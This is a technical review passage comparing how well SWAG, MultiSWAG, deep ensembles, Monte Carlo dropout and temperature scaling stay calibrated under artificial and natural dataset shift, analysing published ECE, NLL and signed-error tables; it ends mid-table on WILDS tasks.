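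The monkeys, a tenth of the images, also raise every method's ECE. If a network has an average confidence of 0.7 on them and gets none right, they add 0.07 to the gap between its overall confidence and its overall accuracy. That gap equals the ECE, with the usual weighting of bins, if the network is overconfident in every bin. The monkeys could therefore account for a large share of SWAG's ECE of 0.1017, and of the other methods' ECEs.

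The ranking by ECE probably survives this problem. The monkeys alone could explain SWAG's lead of 0.035 over temperature-scaled SWA on the WideResNet only if SWAG's confidence on them were 0.35 lower on average, which is a large difference for two methods built on the same averaged weights. They could more easily explain its NLL lead of 0.10. SWAG would only need to give "frog" a probability about 2.7 times as high on the monkeys, for example 0.027 instead of 0.010. Spreading probability more widely over an unfamiliar animal is useful, but it is part of detecting unfamiliar inputs, which the paper tests separately. Scores for the nine shared classes alone would have shown whether the monkeys explain SWAG's lead.

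### Tuning, repetition and the choice of baselines

The learning rate in the final phase of training is the most important setting, because it determines how far the weights move and therefore how wide the Gaussian is. Maddox and colleagues calculated a rate of about 4 from an existing theory, whereas practitioners would use about 0.1. They instead used settings published in earlier work on SWA and halved the covariance, which also worked well in a side experiment on CIFAR-100. The reviewer who asked for ensembles presumed that the learning rate had been tuned on validation data and doubted that SWAG can do without such data. Maddox and colleagues do recommend choosing the rate by validation NLL in practice. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer agreed with this reviewer that the paper overstated how closely SWAG approximates the true posterior, but recommended acceptance because the experiments were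 thorough.

Maddox and colleagues also implemented and tuned the competing methods themselves, from less favourable starting points than SWAG had. The clearest case is dropout, for which they tried only three rates. They reported that all three failed on PreResNet-164, but their tables include a dropout accuracy of 96.18% for that network on CIFAR-10, slightly above SWA's. Either the failure was confined to CIFAR-100 or the description is incomplete. A wider search over dropout rates and positions might have improved the results, so they are better read as a lower limit on what dropout can do.

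Each CIFAR result is the mean of three runs. A standard deviation from so few runs is very uncertain, and the true one could be several times the printed value. All the ImageNet entries and most of the STL-10 entries have a printed standard deviation of 0.0000, which suggests a single run. SWAG leads by 0.035 in ECE for the WideResNet on STL-10, and this lead is consistent across architectures and unlikely to be chance. The difference of 0.002 in NLL for ResNet-152 is weak evidence without repeated runs.

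Recent work has found that SWAG is unusually variable when training data are scarce. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026), between 58% and 88% of SWAG runs on five small datasets succeeded with 30 training examples, and nearly all did with 200. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) leaves SWAG out of its main analysis because too many runs on small training sets collected too few sets of weights. These failures are weak evidence about the 2019 results, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but they are a reason to run SWAG more than once when data are limited.

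The largest gap in the design is that the STL-10 test, which compares SWAG with dropout and temperature scaling on shifted images, includes no deep ensemble. The paper compares SWAG with ensembles only on images like the training data, so it does not show whether SWAG or an ensemble is better calibrated under dataset shift. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) and Seligmann and colleagues later tested both ensembles and SWAG models on corrupted images, and *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) tested both on sleep recordings.

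## The 2019 benchmark of dropout, temperature scaling and ensembles under dataset shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues benchmarked deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling under many kinds of dataset shift. They did not include SWAG.

The benchmark includes *stochastic variational inference*, a Bayesian method that learns a mean and a variance for each weight during training and averages predictions over weights drawn from the resulting distribution. Two variants reduce computation by applying variational inference or dropout only to the last layer.

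### Five datasets and 80 corruptions

Ovadia and colleagues used three image datasets. They trained the small LeNet network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then rotated the test digits or moved them sideways by increasing amounts. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, and tested both on images with 16 types of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, each at five strengths. This gives 80 corrupted versions of each test set, all with the original labels.

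The fourth dataset consists of messages from 20 internet newsgroups. The network learned to classify messages from ten of the groups, and the "shifted" messages came from the other ten. The shifted messages belong to none of the known classes, so they test OOD detection rather than calibration under dataset shift.

The last dataset, from the advertising company Criteo, has 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. The task is to predict whether a user clicks on an advertisement. To create a shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical feature with a random value with some probability, which they raised in steps. This roughly imitates categories that appear and disappear over time.

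Ovadia and colleagues used an automated search to choose settings such as the learning rate and the dropout rate by their log-likelihood on held-out, unshifted data, except on ImageNet, where they did not tune the settings. They also fitted the temperature on unshifted data. No method could therefore adapt to the corruptions in advance, just as a user cannot adapt to a shift they do not know about. Each ensemble had ten members.

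### Results on the corrupted data

The appendix gives each method's quartiles for ECE and the other measures over all the shifted versions of a dataset. The upper quartile for dropout may therefore come from a different corruption than the upper quartile for the ensemble.

| Data and measure | Single network | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median ECE | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
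| CIFAR-10, upper-quartile ECE | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10, median NLL | 1.120 | 0.871 | 0.771 | 0.653 |
| ImageNet, median ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper-quartile ECE | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| ImageNet, median NLL | 2.912 | 2.837 | 3.046 | 2.446 |
| Criteo, median ECE | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Criteo, upper-quartile ECE | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |
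| Criteo, median NLL | 0.788 | 0.829 | 0.577 | 0.552 |

The table leaves out the outer quartiles of NLL because their labels for CIFAR-10 appear to be swapped. For the single network, the value labelled the 25th percentile is 2.356 and the one labelled the 75th is 0.578. Ovadia and colleagues may have computed quartiles of the log-likelihood and then changed the sign, which would swap the outer quartiles but not affect the median.

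On CIFAR-10, all three methods greatly reduced the median ECE, and the difference between dropout and the ensemble was too small to matter. At the lower quartile, temperature scaling (0.022) and dropout (0.021) were slightly better than the ensemble (0.031). The ensemble was better on the most damaging corruptions, where its upper-quartile ECE was about 0.07 lower than that of the other two. On ImageNet, the ensemble had the lowest median ECE, and its upper-quartile ECE was less than half that of dropout.

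Ensembles also had the lowest median NLL on all three datasets. On the image datasets, this is partly because they classified more of the corrupted images correctly than any other method. The tables do not include the spread between training runs, so small differences in them deserve little weight.

### Why one temperature is not enough

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, temperature scaling gave a low ECE on the original test images and on mildly corrupted ones. As the corruption became stronger, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the fixed temperature left the models overconfident.

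On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling reduced the median ECE by 61% relative to the unscaled network, but the upper quartile by only 38%. The ensemble reduced them by 71% and 62%. On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the median by 29% and the upper quartile by 21%, whereas the ensemble reduced both by more than two thirds. On strongly shifted MNIST digits, nearly every method apart from the unscaled single network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling.

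On the advertising data, temperature scaling was worse than doing nothing. The scaled network had a higher ECE and a higher NLL than the unscaled one at the median and at both quartiles. The fitted temperature was almost certainly below 1, which makes predictions more confident. This follows from the NLL values, provided that both results come from the same trained network:

- An extremely high temperature gives "click" and "no click" a probability of 0.5 each, and the NLL is then 0.69.
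- For fixed logits, NLL is a convex function of 1/T. Any temperature above 1 would therefore give an NLL no higher than the larger of 0.69 and the unscaled network's NLL.
- The unscaled network had a median NLL of 0.788 and the scaled one 0.829, so the temperature cannot have been above 1.

The network was trained for only one pass through the training data and was presumably a little underconfident on the validation set. Temperature scaling corrected this by raising its confidence. When the shift made the network overconfident, the raised confidence made the overconfidence worse.

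### Exceptions to the ranking

Variational inference was the best method on shifted MNIST digits. It had the lowest accuracy on the original test digits, but under strong shift it had by far the best Brier score because it made fewer confident mistakes. This advantage did not hold on larger problems. On CIFAR-10 its median NLL of 0.823 was worse than that of dropout and the ensemble, and Ovadia and colleagues struggled to get it to work on ImageNet. On Criteo it had an ECE of 0.254 and a Brier score of 0.512 at every quartile. A model that predicted "no click" with near certainty for every advertisement would get about the same values, since about a quarter of the examples are clicks.

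Dropout had a much lower ECE than the single network on ImageNet, but a higher NLL and Brier score at all three quartiles. Its confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but its probabilities were less useful overall. A dropout rate too high for the network could have this effect, and ImageNet was the dataset on which the rate had not been tuned. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout "consistently performed better than temperature scaling", which is true of ECE on ImageNet but not of NLL or the Brier score.

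They also write that dropout at the last layer did worse than the single network on shifted data. Their tables only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, last-layer dropout had a slightly higher median ECE than the single network (0.136 against 0.127) but a slightly lower median NLL, and on ImageNet it did better on both measures.

On Criteo, dropout had the lowest median and upper-quartile ECE, and the ensemble's ECE was slightly higher than the single network's. But the ensemble's NLL was much lower, at 0.552 against 0.788 for the single network. Its reliability, the part of the Brier score that measures calibration, was also better than the other methods' over most of the range of shifts. Reliability squares the gaps between predicted and true frequencies, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. The ensemble may have avoided the largest gaps without reducing the average gap. Once random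 replacement affected more than 60% of the categorical features, dropout overtook the ensemble on the Brier score too.

### How many members an ensemble needs

Ovadia and colleagues varied the size of the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and measured the Brier score on images with increasing Gaussian blur. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 members, did better, but five members gave most of the gain, and they conclude that five may be enough. The main comparison used ten, so its results are probably slightly better than an ensemble of five would achieve. They tested ensemble size only on blurred images, although nothing suggests that blur is unusual in this respect. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not bring the same benefit.

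### Later tests of the ranking

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the 2019 ranking of the single network, dropout and the ensemble on CIFAR-10. It followed the 2019 protocol with an 18-layer residual network and five random seeds, but used only the strongest level of corruption and did not include temperature scaling.

| Method | ECE, original images | NLL, original images | Accuracy, strongest corruption | ECE, strongest corruption | NLL, strongest corruption |
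|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.237 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 2.545 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.210 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 2.054 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.152 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 1.682 |

Dropout and the ensemble were about equally accurate on the corrupted images, so the ensemble's lower NLL must come from better probabilities. The ensemble's members disagreed much more on corrupted images than on the original ones, which lowers the confidence of their averaged prediction. The ensemble was still far from calibrated. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.78 at an accuracy of 57.5%.

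Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, that ensembles were better calibrated than their members on eight image tasks with natural shifts. Their ensembles had only three members, drawn at random from a pool of networks with different architectures, so the result supports ensembling in general more than the kind of ensemble tested in 2019.

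Two 2026 studies found little benefit from ensembles, for different reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures with artificial clouds, sensor noise and motion blur, and found that ensembles could not counteract the loss of calibration. But each ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers on one frozen encoder. The training loss of a linear classifier is convex, so different random starts lead to nearly the same solution, and averaging the predictions changes little. The result is a reason to avoid this low-compute form of ensemble, but it is not evidence against ensembles of full networks.

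*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) is a more direct exception. It reports that ensembles of five graph neural networks, which make predictions about the nodes of a graph such as a set of linked users, gave little gain over a single model. This held both on familiar data and on test nodes from differently connected parts of the graph. The shifted test covered only two datasets.

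The ranking of dropout and ensembles is less certain when training data are scarce. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* compared them on regression tasks without dataset shift, using a proper scoring rule. On a synthetic dataset, the ensemble was almost certainly better with 30 training examples and dropout with 50 or more. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout led with 50 examples and the ensemble with 200. These findings do not contradict the 2019 results, which come from training sets of thousands to millions of examples, but they make the 2019 results a poor guide for very small training sets.

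### Later tests of temperature scaling

Newer work confirms that a temperature fitted on clean data does not reliably protect against strong shift. Lehmann and colleagues fitted one on 400 clean images per dataset. The classifiers already had an average ECE of about 0.04 on clean data, so the temperature had little to correct. Under moderately heavy cloud, their accuracy fell from 84% to 34% and most of them became badly overconfident, which temperature scaling could not correct.

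In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found a case where temperature scaling worsens calibration. They compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which were pretrained on a much larger image collection before their final training on ImageNet. The newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. Temperature scaling corrected this very well, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But on corrupted images, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption strengths and by 0.034 at the fifth.

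The mechanism is probably the same as on the Criteo data. Suppose a two-class network is right 85% of the time at a confidence of 0.75. The best temperature is about 0.63, which raises the confidence to 0.85. If corruption then lowers the accuracy to 70% without changing the size of the logits, the unscaled network's confidence is too high by 0.05 and the scaled network's by 0.15. The claim that temperature scaling is better than nothing under shift therefore holds only for networks that are overconfident to begin with. In the same study, scaling still helped the older ResNet and Vision Transformer on two naturally shifted versions of ImageNet.

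To make the temperature more robust, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the validation data, equal to about a tenth of the original set. For single networks, this improved calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks but sometimes worsened it on the original data. Since textures belong to none of the classes, these images presumably raise the temperature, which helps if the network is later overconfident.

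The same method often made ensembles worse, so Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fitting an ordinary temperature to each member before averaging. This gave a lower ECE on shifted data than scaling after averaging, though a higher one on the original data. This is probably because averaging calibrated networks leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident, and a temperature fitted afterwards removes this margin against overconfidence. Ovadia and colleagues had treated temperature scaling and ensembles as alternatives and did not report results for the two combined.

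### Whether calibration always gets worse

According to Ovadia and colleagues, the quality of the probabilities declines as shift increases, whatever the method. The architecture and the training data strongly affect how fast it declines. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Calibration generally worsened with corruption, but much more slowly in Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use convolutions, than in the other families.

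Hekler and colleagues also found that the ECE of their newer networks fell as the corruption became stronger. The networks started out underconfident, so the usual drop in accuracy on corrupted images brought their accuracy closer to their confidence. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, ECE rose with the corruption, as it usually does.

Ovadia and colleagues also concluded in 2019 that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that it does carry over across architectures, since the best-calibrated networks on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on several shifted versions of it. The two findings are compatible, because Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on a fixed architecture. But the 2021 finding does not always hold either. Lehmann and colleagues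 ranked their 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again under moderately heavy cloud, and the rank correlation was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The encoders differed little in calibration on clean images, so their order there may have been largely due to chance. Under cloud the differences were large and fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between moderately heavy and complete cover. A user choosing between networks with similar ECEs on clean data would therefore learn more from testing them on artificially corrupted images.

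## SWAG and ensembles on artificially corrupted images

Two studies, one from 2020 and one from 2023, tested both SWAG and deep ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Both found that SWAG helps under strong corruption, but they disagree on whether an ensemble of SWAG models is well calibrated. Neither of the large 2019 studies compared the two methods on shifted images.

### Ensembles with the same number of training runs

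In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov repeated the CIFAR-10 part of the 2019 benchmark with a 20-layer residual network. They left out one corruption, frost, because they had trouble producing the images. They compared deep ensembles with MultiSWAG and with *MultiSWA*, which averages the predictions of independently trained SWA networks. They varied the number of training runs, keeping it equal across the three methods. With ten runs, the deep ensemble and MultiSWA each average the predictions of ten networks, while MultiSWAG draws 20 networks from each of ten Gaussians and averages the predictions of all 200.

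MultiSWAG had a much lower NLL than the deep ensemble on strongly corrupted images. On mildly corrupted ones, its advantage was clearest when there were only a few training runs. With ten runs for each method, MultiSWAG also had the lowest ECE at the higher levels of corruption. MultiSWA also did better than the deep ensemble and takes no more computation at test time, so a user who is training several networks anyway can get part of the benefit with almost no extra work. Wilson and Izmailov present these results as plots, which show which method was ahead but are a poor basis for saying by how much. They warn that the vertical scale of their summary plot makes the differences hard to see.

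A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, says of this work that MultiSWAG "recovers much of the gap with deep ensembles". This understates the 2020 result, in which MultiSWAG outperformed deep ensembles with the same number of training runs. It may also suggest that MultiSWAG avoids the computation needed to train an ensemble, which it does not.

### One SWAG model against an ensemble

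A single SWAG model avoids that drawback. Seligmann and colleagues compared it with a deep ensemble, and also tested dropout, MultiSWAG and several other methods. They used a 20-layer residual network and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test images (level 0) and on corrupted versions at levels 1, 3 and 5.

Nearly all the models trained for 300 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule. SWAG built its Gaussian from 30 sets of weights, and the dropout network applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 after every convolutional and linear layer. Predictions were averaged over 50 weight draws for SWAG and 50 masks for dropout. The networks used *filter response normalisation* instead of batch normalisation. It keeps no running statistics from the training data, so SWAG did not have to update them for each draw, as it usually does. The ensembles generally had five members.

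| Level and method | Accuracy | ECE | Signed error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | | | | |
| Single network | 0.925 | 0.045 | −0.045 | 0.296 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.927 | 0.008 | +0.007 | 0.216 |
| SWAG | 0.921 | 0.042 | +0.042 | 0.250 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.944 | 0.010 | +0.003 | 0.174 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.940 | 0.099 | +0.099 | 0.258 |
| **Level 3** | | | | |
| Single network | 0.805 | 0.128 | −0.128 | 0.863 |
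| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.777 | 0.047 | −0.047 | 0.733 |
| SWAG | 0.806 | 0.032 | +0.031 | 0.593 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.838 | 0.027 | −0.027 | 0.518 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.839 | 0.117 | +0.117 | 0.556 |
| **Level 5** | | | | |
| Single network | 0.689 | 0.217 | −0.217 | 1.494 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.629 | 0.141 | −0.141 | 1.312 |
| SWAG | 0.696 | 0.018 | −0.012 | 0.927 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.733 | 0.075 | −0.075 | 0.937 |
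| MultiSWAG | 0.728 | 0.082 | +0.082 | 0.841 |

On the original images, the deep ensemble was clearly better than SWAG, with an NLL of 0.174 against 0.250 and a quarter of SWAG's ECE. Dropout also beat SWAG on both measures. The ensemble's lead over SWAG in NLL stayed close to 0.08 at levels 1 and 3, then disappeared at level 5. SWAG's NLL was 0.010 lower there, but this difference is too small to separate the two methods, given 95% confidence intervals of ±0.036 for the ensemble and ±0.025 for SWAG. The ensemble was still 3.7 percentage points more accurate at level 5, but its overconfidence cancelled the benefit to NLL.

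SWAG's advantage in ECE is also limited to the strongest corruption. At level 1, the ensemble had an ECE of 0.014 and SWAG had 0.047. At level 3 they were about equal, and at level 5 SWAG had 0.018 and the ensemble 0.075. Based on these figures, a user who expects mild or moderate corruption would do better with the ensemble, if they have enough compute for the extra training.

### How the signed error changes with corruption

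The signed error shows why SWAG overtakes the ensemble. When the differences between accuracy and confidence keep their signs, the weighted sum over the bins is just the overall accuracy minus the mean confidence:

$$\text{sECE} = \text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}.$$

The signed error therefore does not depend on the choice of bins, and one can calculate the mean confidence from the table. SWAG had an accuracy of 0.921 and a signed error of +0.042 on the original images, so its mean confidence was 0.879, compared with 0.708 at level 5. Corruption lowers both accuracy and confidence, and the signed error stays the same only if they fall by the same amount.

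| Method | Signed error, level 0 | Fall in accuracy | Fall in confidence | Signed error, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.045 | 0.236 | 0.064 | −0.217 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | +0.007 | 0.298 | 0.150 | −0.141 |
| SWAG | +0.042 | 0.225 | 0.171 | −0.012 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.003 | 0.211 | 0.133 | −0.075 |
| MultiSWAG | +0.099 | 0.212 | 0.195 | +0.082 |

Every method drifted towards overconfidence. SWAG's signed error fell by 0.054 and the ensemble's by 0.078. At level 5, SWAG's signed error was 0.063 higher than the ensemble's. About three fifths of this advantage (0.039) was already there on the original images, because SWAG was underconfident and the ensemble was not. The other 0.024 comes from SWAG's smaller drift.

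The first part is much more certain than the second. If the errors in the published values are independent, the difference in drift could be between about 0.013 and 0.035. Most of this difference also arose under mild and moderate corruption. Between levels 3 and 5, SWAG's signed error fell by 0.043 and the ensemble's by 0.048, a gap of only 0.005.

Most of the gap between SWAG and dropout, by contrast, developed as corruption increased. SWAG's signed error was 0.035 higher than dropout's at the start and 0.129 higher at level 5. Dropout's signed error changed more mainly because dropout lost more accuracy. Its confidence fell by 0.150, more than the ensemble's, but its accuracy fell by 0.298.

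The same study also tested MultiiVON, an ensemble of models trained by a form of variational inference. Its signed error fell by 0.077, about as much as the deep ensemble's, but it started at +0.077 and so ended at zero. Its ECE at level 5 was only 0.025, yet it was less accurate than the deep ensemble (0.657 against 0.733) and had a higher NLL (0.998 against 0.937). A low ECE under strong corruption may just mean that a method was underconfident by about the right amount before the shift.

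The drift also depends partly on the starting point. Suppose the logits of a two-class network differ by 5, which gives a confidence of 0.993. If corruption halves that difference, the confidence falls to 0.924, a drop of 0.07. If a temperature of 2 had already halved the logits, the same corruption would have lowered the confidence from 0.924 to 0.777, a drop of 0.15. Confidence close to 1 changes little when the logits shrink, so a less confident model can react more strongly to corruption. Some of SWAG's smaller drift may therefore result from its underconfidence, in which case the split above understates the starting point's contribution.

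Seligmann and colleagues did not include temperature scaling, but it could remove most of SWAG's calibration advantage over the ensemble on corrupted images. SWAG was underconfident on clean images, so a temperature fitted to them would presumably make it more confident. If that removed the whole starting error of 0.042 and the drift stayed the same, SWAG would end at −0.054, not far from the ensemble's −0.075.

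SWAG's ECE of 0.018 also depends on the highest corruption level tested. Its signed error crossed zero between levels 3 and 5, falling by about 0.04 for each ten points of accuracy lost over that range. At that rate, losing another 12 points would leave SWAG overconfident by about 0.06. A loss that large is plausible, since the ensemble's accuracy at the same nominal level was only 57.5% in the 2026 replication by Zamyatin and colleagues, compared with 73.3% here. The two studies used different architectures and training, and the 2023 networks may have been more robust because of their normalisation layers.

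### Why MultiSWAG has the best NLL but not the best ECE

At level 5, MultiSWAG had the lowest NLL of all the methods, 0.841, but its ECE of 0.082 was more than four times SWAG's. Averaging the predictions of several models lowers the mean confidence or leaves it unchanged, and it usually raises accuracy. Both changes increase the signed error. For SWAG at level 5, ensembling lowered the mean confidence from 0.708 to 0.646 and raised the accuracy from 0.696 to 0.728. The signed error therefore rose from −0.012 to 0.082, which is clearly underconfident.

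The same effect is useful when the members are overconfident. At level 5, ensembling raised the signed error from −0.217 to −0.075 for ordinary networks and from −0.141 to −0.069 for dropout networks. MultiSWAG applies two methods that both lower confidence, and on these images one was already enough.

NLL penalises this underconfidence only lightly. Suppose a network is right on 90% of a group of predictions. Counting only whether each prediction is right or wrong, a confidence of 0.90 gives an NLL of 0.33, 0.81 gives 0.36 and 0.99 gives 0.47. The last two are both 0.09 away from the accuracy, but the overconfident one raises NLL almost five times as much. This probably explains most of MultiSWAG's lead over the deep ensemble, because the two were about equally accurate at level 5 and had similar ECEs, but MultiSWAG was underconfident and the deep ensemble was overconfident. MultiSWAG's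 lead over a single SWAG model must have another source, since SWAG was better calibrated. MultiSWAG was 3.2 points more accurate, and the disagreement among its members may also have helped it to separate easy images from hard ones.

On the original images, MultiSWAG was underconfident enough to hurt its NLL, which was 0.258, compared with 0.174 for the deep ensemble and 0.250 for a single SWAG model. An ensemble's NLL cannot exceed the average NLL of its members, so the SWAG models inside MultiSWAG must have been worse on average than those tested alone, perhaps because MultiSWAG divided its 50 draws among them. It might have done somewhat better with 50 draws for each member.

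Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, found the same pattern with IVON, an optimiser that trains networks by variational inference. On clean CIFAR-10 images, one IVON model had an ECE of 0.008 and an NLL of 0.219. An ensemble of five IVON models had a lower NLL (0.179) but a higher ECE (0.029). It also had a lower NLL and a higher ECE than a deep ensemble of five ordinary networks, whose NLL was 0.198.

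### Where the 2020 and 2023 studies disagree

Both studies found that MultiSWAG had a lower NLL than a deep ensemble under the strongest corruption, but their results differ for weaker corruption. Wilson and Izmailov found that MultiSWAG typically had a lower NLL when there were few training runs, even for mild corruption. In the 2023 study, it had a higher NLL than the deep ensemble at levels 0, 1 and 3.

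The results conflict more on ECE. In 2020, MultiSWAG had a lower ECE than the deep ensemble at the higher corruption levels. In 2023, its ECE was more than four times the ensemble's at level 3 (0.117 against 0.027). At level 5 it was slightly higher than the ensemble's, but the confidence intervals overlap.

The most likely reason is that the SWAG models differed. Wilson and Izmailov used the settings that Maddox and colleagues had chosen for a deeper residual network, where SWAG's ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images was only 0.005. The SWAG models of 2023 were underconfident by 0.042 on clean images, so their Gaussians were probably too wide for the network. If the 2020 models were overconfident by, say, 0.08 under strong corruption, a shift of 0.094 toward underconfidence, as in the 2023 study, would have left MultiSWAG almost perfectly calibrated. The 2023 models were already calibrated before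 this shift, so it made MultiSWAG underconfident.

The number of members is a less convincing explanation. The 2020 study used up to ten members. Using more should make MultiSWAG less confident, which would have worsened its ECE if its members had been like those in the 2023 study. Wilson and Izmailov did not report a signed error, so their results cannot confirm that the width of the Gaussian is responsible.

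### SWAG's starting point in newer studies

If SWAG's calibration under corruption depends so much on its calibration on clean images, it matters whether the underconfidence found in 2023 is typical. Shen and colleagues and *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) have since tested SWAG on clean CIFAR-10 images, also with a 20-layer residual network.

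| Study | SWAG, NLL | SWAG, ECE | Dropout, NLL | Dropout, ECE | Ensemble, NLL | Ensemble, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seligmann and colleagues | 0.250 | 0.042 | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 0.010 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.230 | 0.024 | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* | 0.251 | 0.009 | 0.230 | 0.010 | – | – |

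SWAG's NLL was similar in all three studies, but its ECE varied almost fivefold. Different bins could cause some of this variation but are unlikely to be the main cause, because dropout's ECE was between 0.008 and 0.010 each time. A more plausible cause is the learning rate at the end of training, which sets the width of the Gaussian.

The 2024 and 2025 papers report only unsigned ECE for SWAG, so they do not show whether SWAG was overconfident or underconfident. With the 2023 study's drift of 0.054 toward overconfidence under corruption, a SWAG model that started at +0.024 would end at −0.030, and one that started at −0.024 would end at −0.078, about as overconfident as the deep ensemble. The ECE of 0.018 at level 5 is therefore a result for one SWAG configuration and may not hold for SWAG in general.

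SWAG can also be worse calibrated than an ordinary network. In the 2025 paper, SWAG raised the ECE of a small LeNet trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, from 0.022 to 0.043 and its NLL from 0.293 to 0.342.

### Dropout under heavy noise

Dropout also does not always perform as poorly as it did in the 2023 study. There, its accuracy at corruption level 5 was six points below the single network's, whereas Zamyatin and colleagues found dropout two points more accurate than the single network under the strongest corruption. A dropout rate of 0.1 after every layer may have been too high for the small network in the 2023 study, which would also explain much of its overconfidence on corrupted images.

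*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports a case where dropout did better than a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. At noise level 1, the ensemble had the lower NLL (0.486 against 0.517), but dropout had the lower ECE. At level 3, dropout had both the lower NLL (1.889 against 2.212) and the lower ECE (0.184 against 0.276). At level 5, both methods classified fewer than 20% of images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing, and their ECEs were almost equal at about 0.26.

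The paper's explanation is that randomly removing features during training makes a network more robust to noise. That would not necessarily help with blur, fog or changes in brightness, so the noise result does not overturn the ranking from the broader tests. It does suggest that users who expect noisy images should compare the methods on noise rather than rely on averages over many corruptions.

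## Shifts that arise in real data

Deep ensembles have a clearer lead in calibration under natural shifts than under artificial image corruption. On three image-classification tasks with natural shifts, they were much better calibrated than a single network, Monte Carlo dropout or SWAG. SWAG was better calibrated than the ensemble on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but under natural shifts it improved little on a single network and was sometimes worse.

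### How natural shifts differ from added noise

Corrupting test images changes only their appearance, not how common each class is. Natural shifts usually change several things at once. An automatic camera at a new site photographs a different mix of animals against a different background. A new hospital may have both different scanners and sicker patients.

A change in how common the classes are can spoil calibration even if the images look the same as before. Suppose a network looks for a disease that 20% of patients have, and correctly gives a certain kind of scan a probability of 0.5. The odds of disease are 1 to 4 before the scan and 1 to 1 after it, so such scans must be four times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, the odds after the same scan should be 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. If z is the network's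 log-odds of disease, π the old share of sick patients and π′ the new one, the correct value becomes

$$z' = z + \log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

In this example the correction adds 1.39 to every z. Temperature scaling divides z by a constant, so it cannot make this correction and would leave the probability of 0.5 unchanged. Averaging several networks does not help either, because they were all trained on data with the same share of sick patients. Class frequencies change in four of the eight natural shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues tested.

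The network's design can also cause some of the damage. Seligmann and colleagues found that their networks lost accuracy on shifted tissue images from the Camelyon17 dataset, mostly because the statistics recorded by batch normalisation did not fit the new images. When the layers used the statistics of the current test batch instead, the gap in accuracy between familiar and shifted images disappeared. Seligmann and colleagues therefore used no recorded statistics in any of their networks. This removes one cause of poor results under shift, but it means their figures may not carry over to networks with ordinary batch normalisation.

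### Animals, land use and cells

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts, all taken from real applications. Seligmann and colleagues tested three of its image-classification tasks:

- **iWildCam** asks which of 182 animal species appears in a photograph from an automatic camera. The test photographs come from cameras at new locations.
- **FMoW** asks which of 62 types of building or land use appears in a satellite image. The test images come from different years than the training images, and the main score is the accuracy in whichever of five world regions the network does worst.
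- **RxRx1** asks which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received. The test images come from new experimental batches.

Training for each task started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, with its last layer replaced by a new random one. All five members of an ensemble therefore shared the same starting weights except in the last layer, so they varied much less than the members of a usual ensemble. SWAG averaged predictions over ten weight draws, and dropout averaged them over ten masks.

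| Task and method | Accuracy | ECE | Signed error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **iWildCam, new cameras** | | | | |
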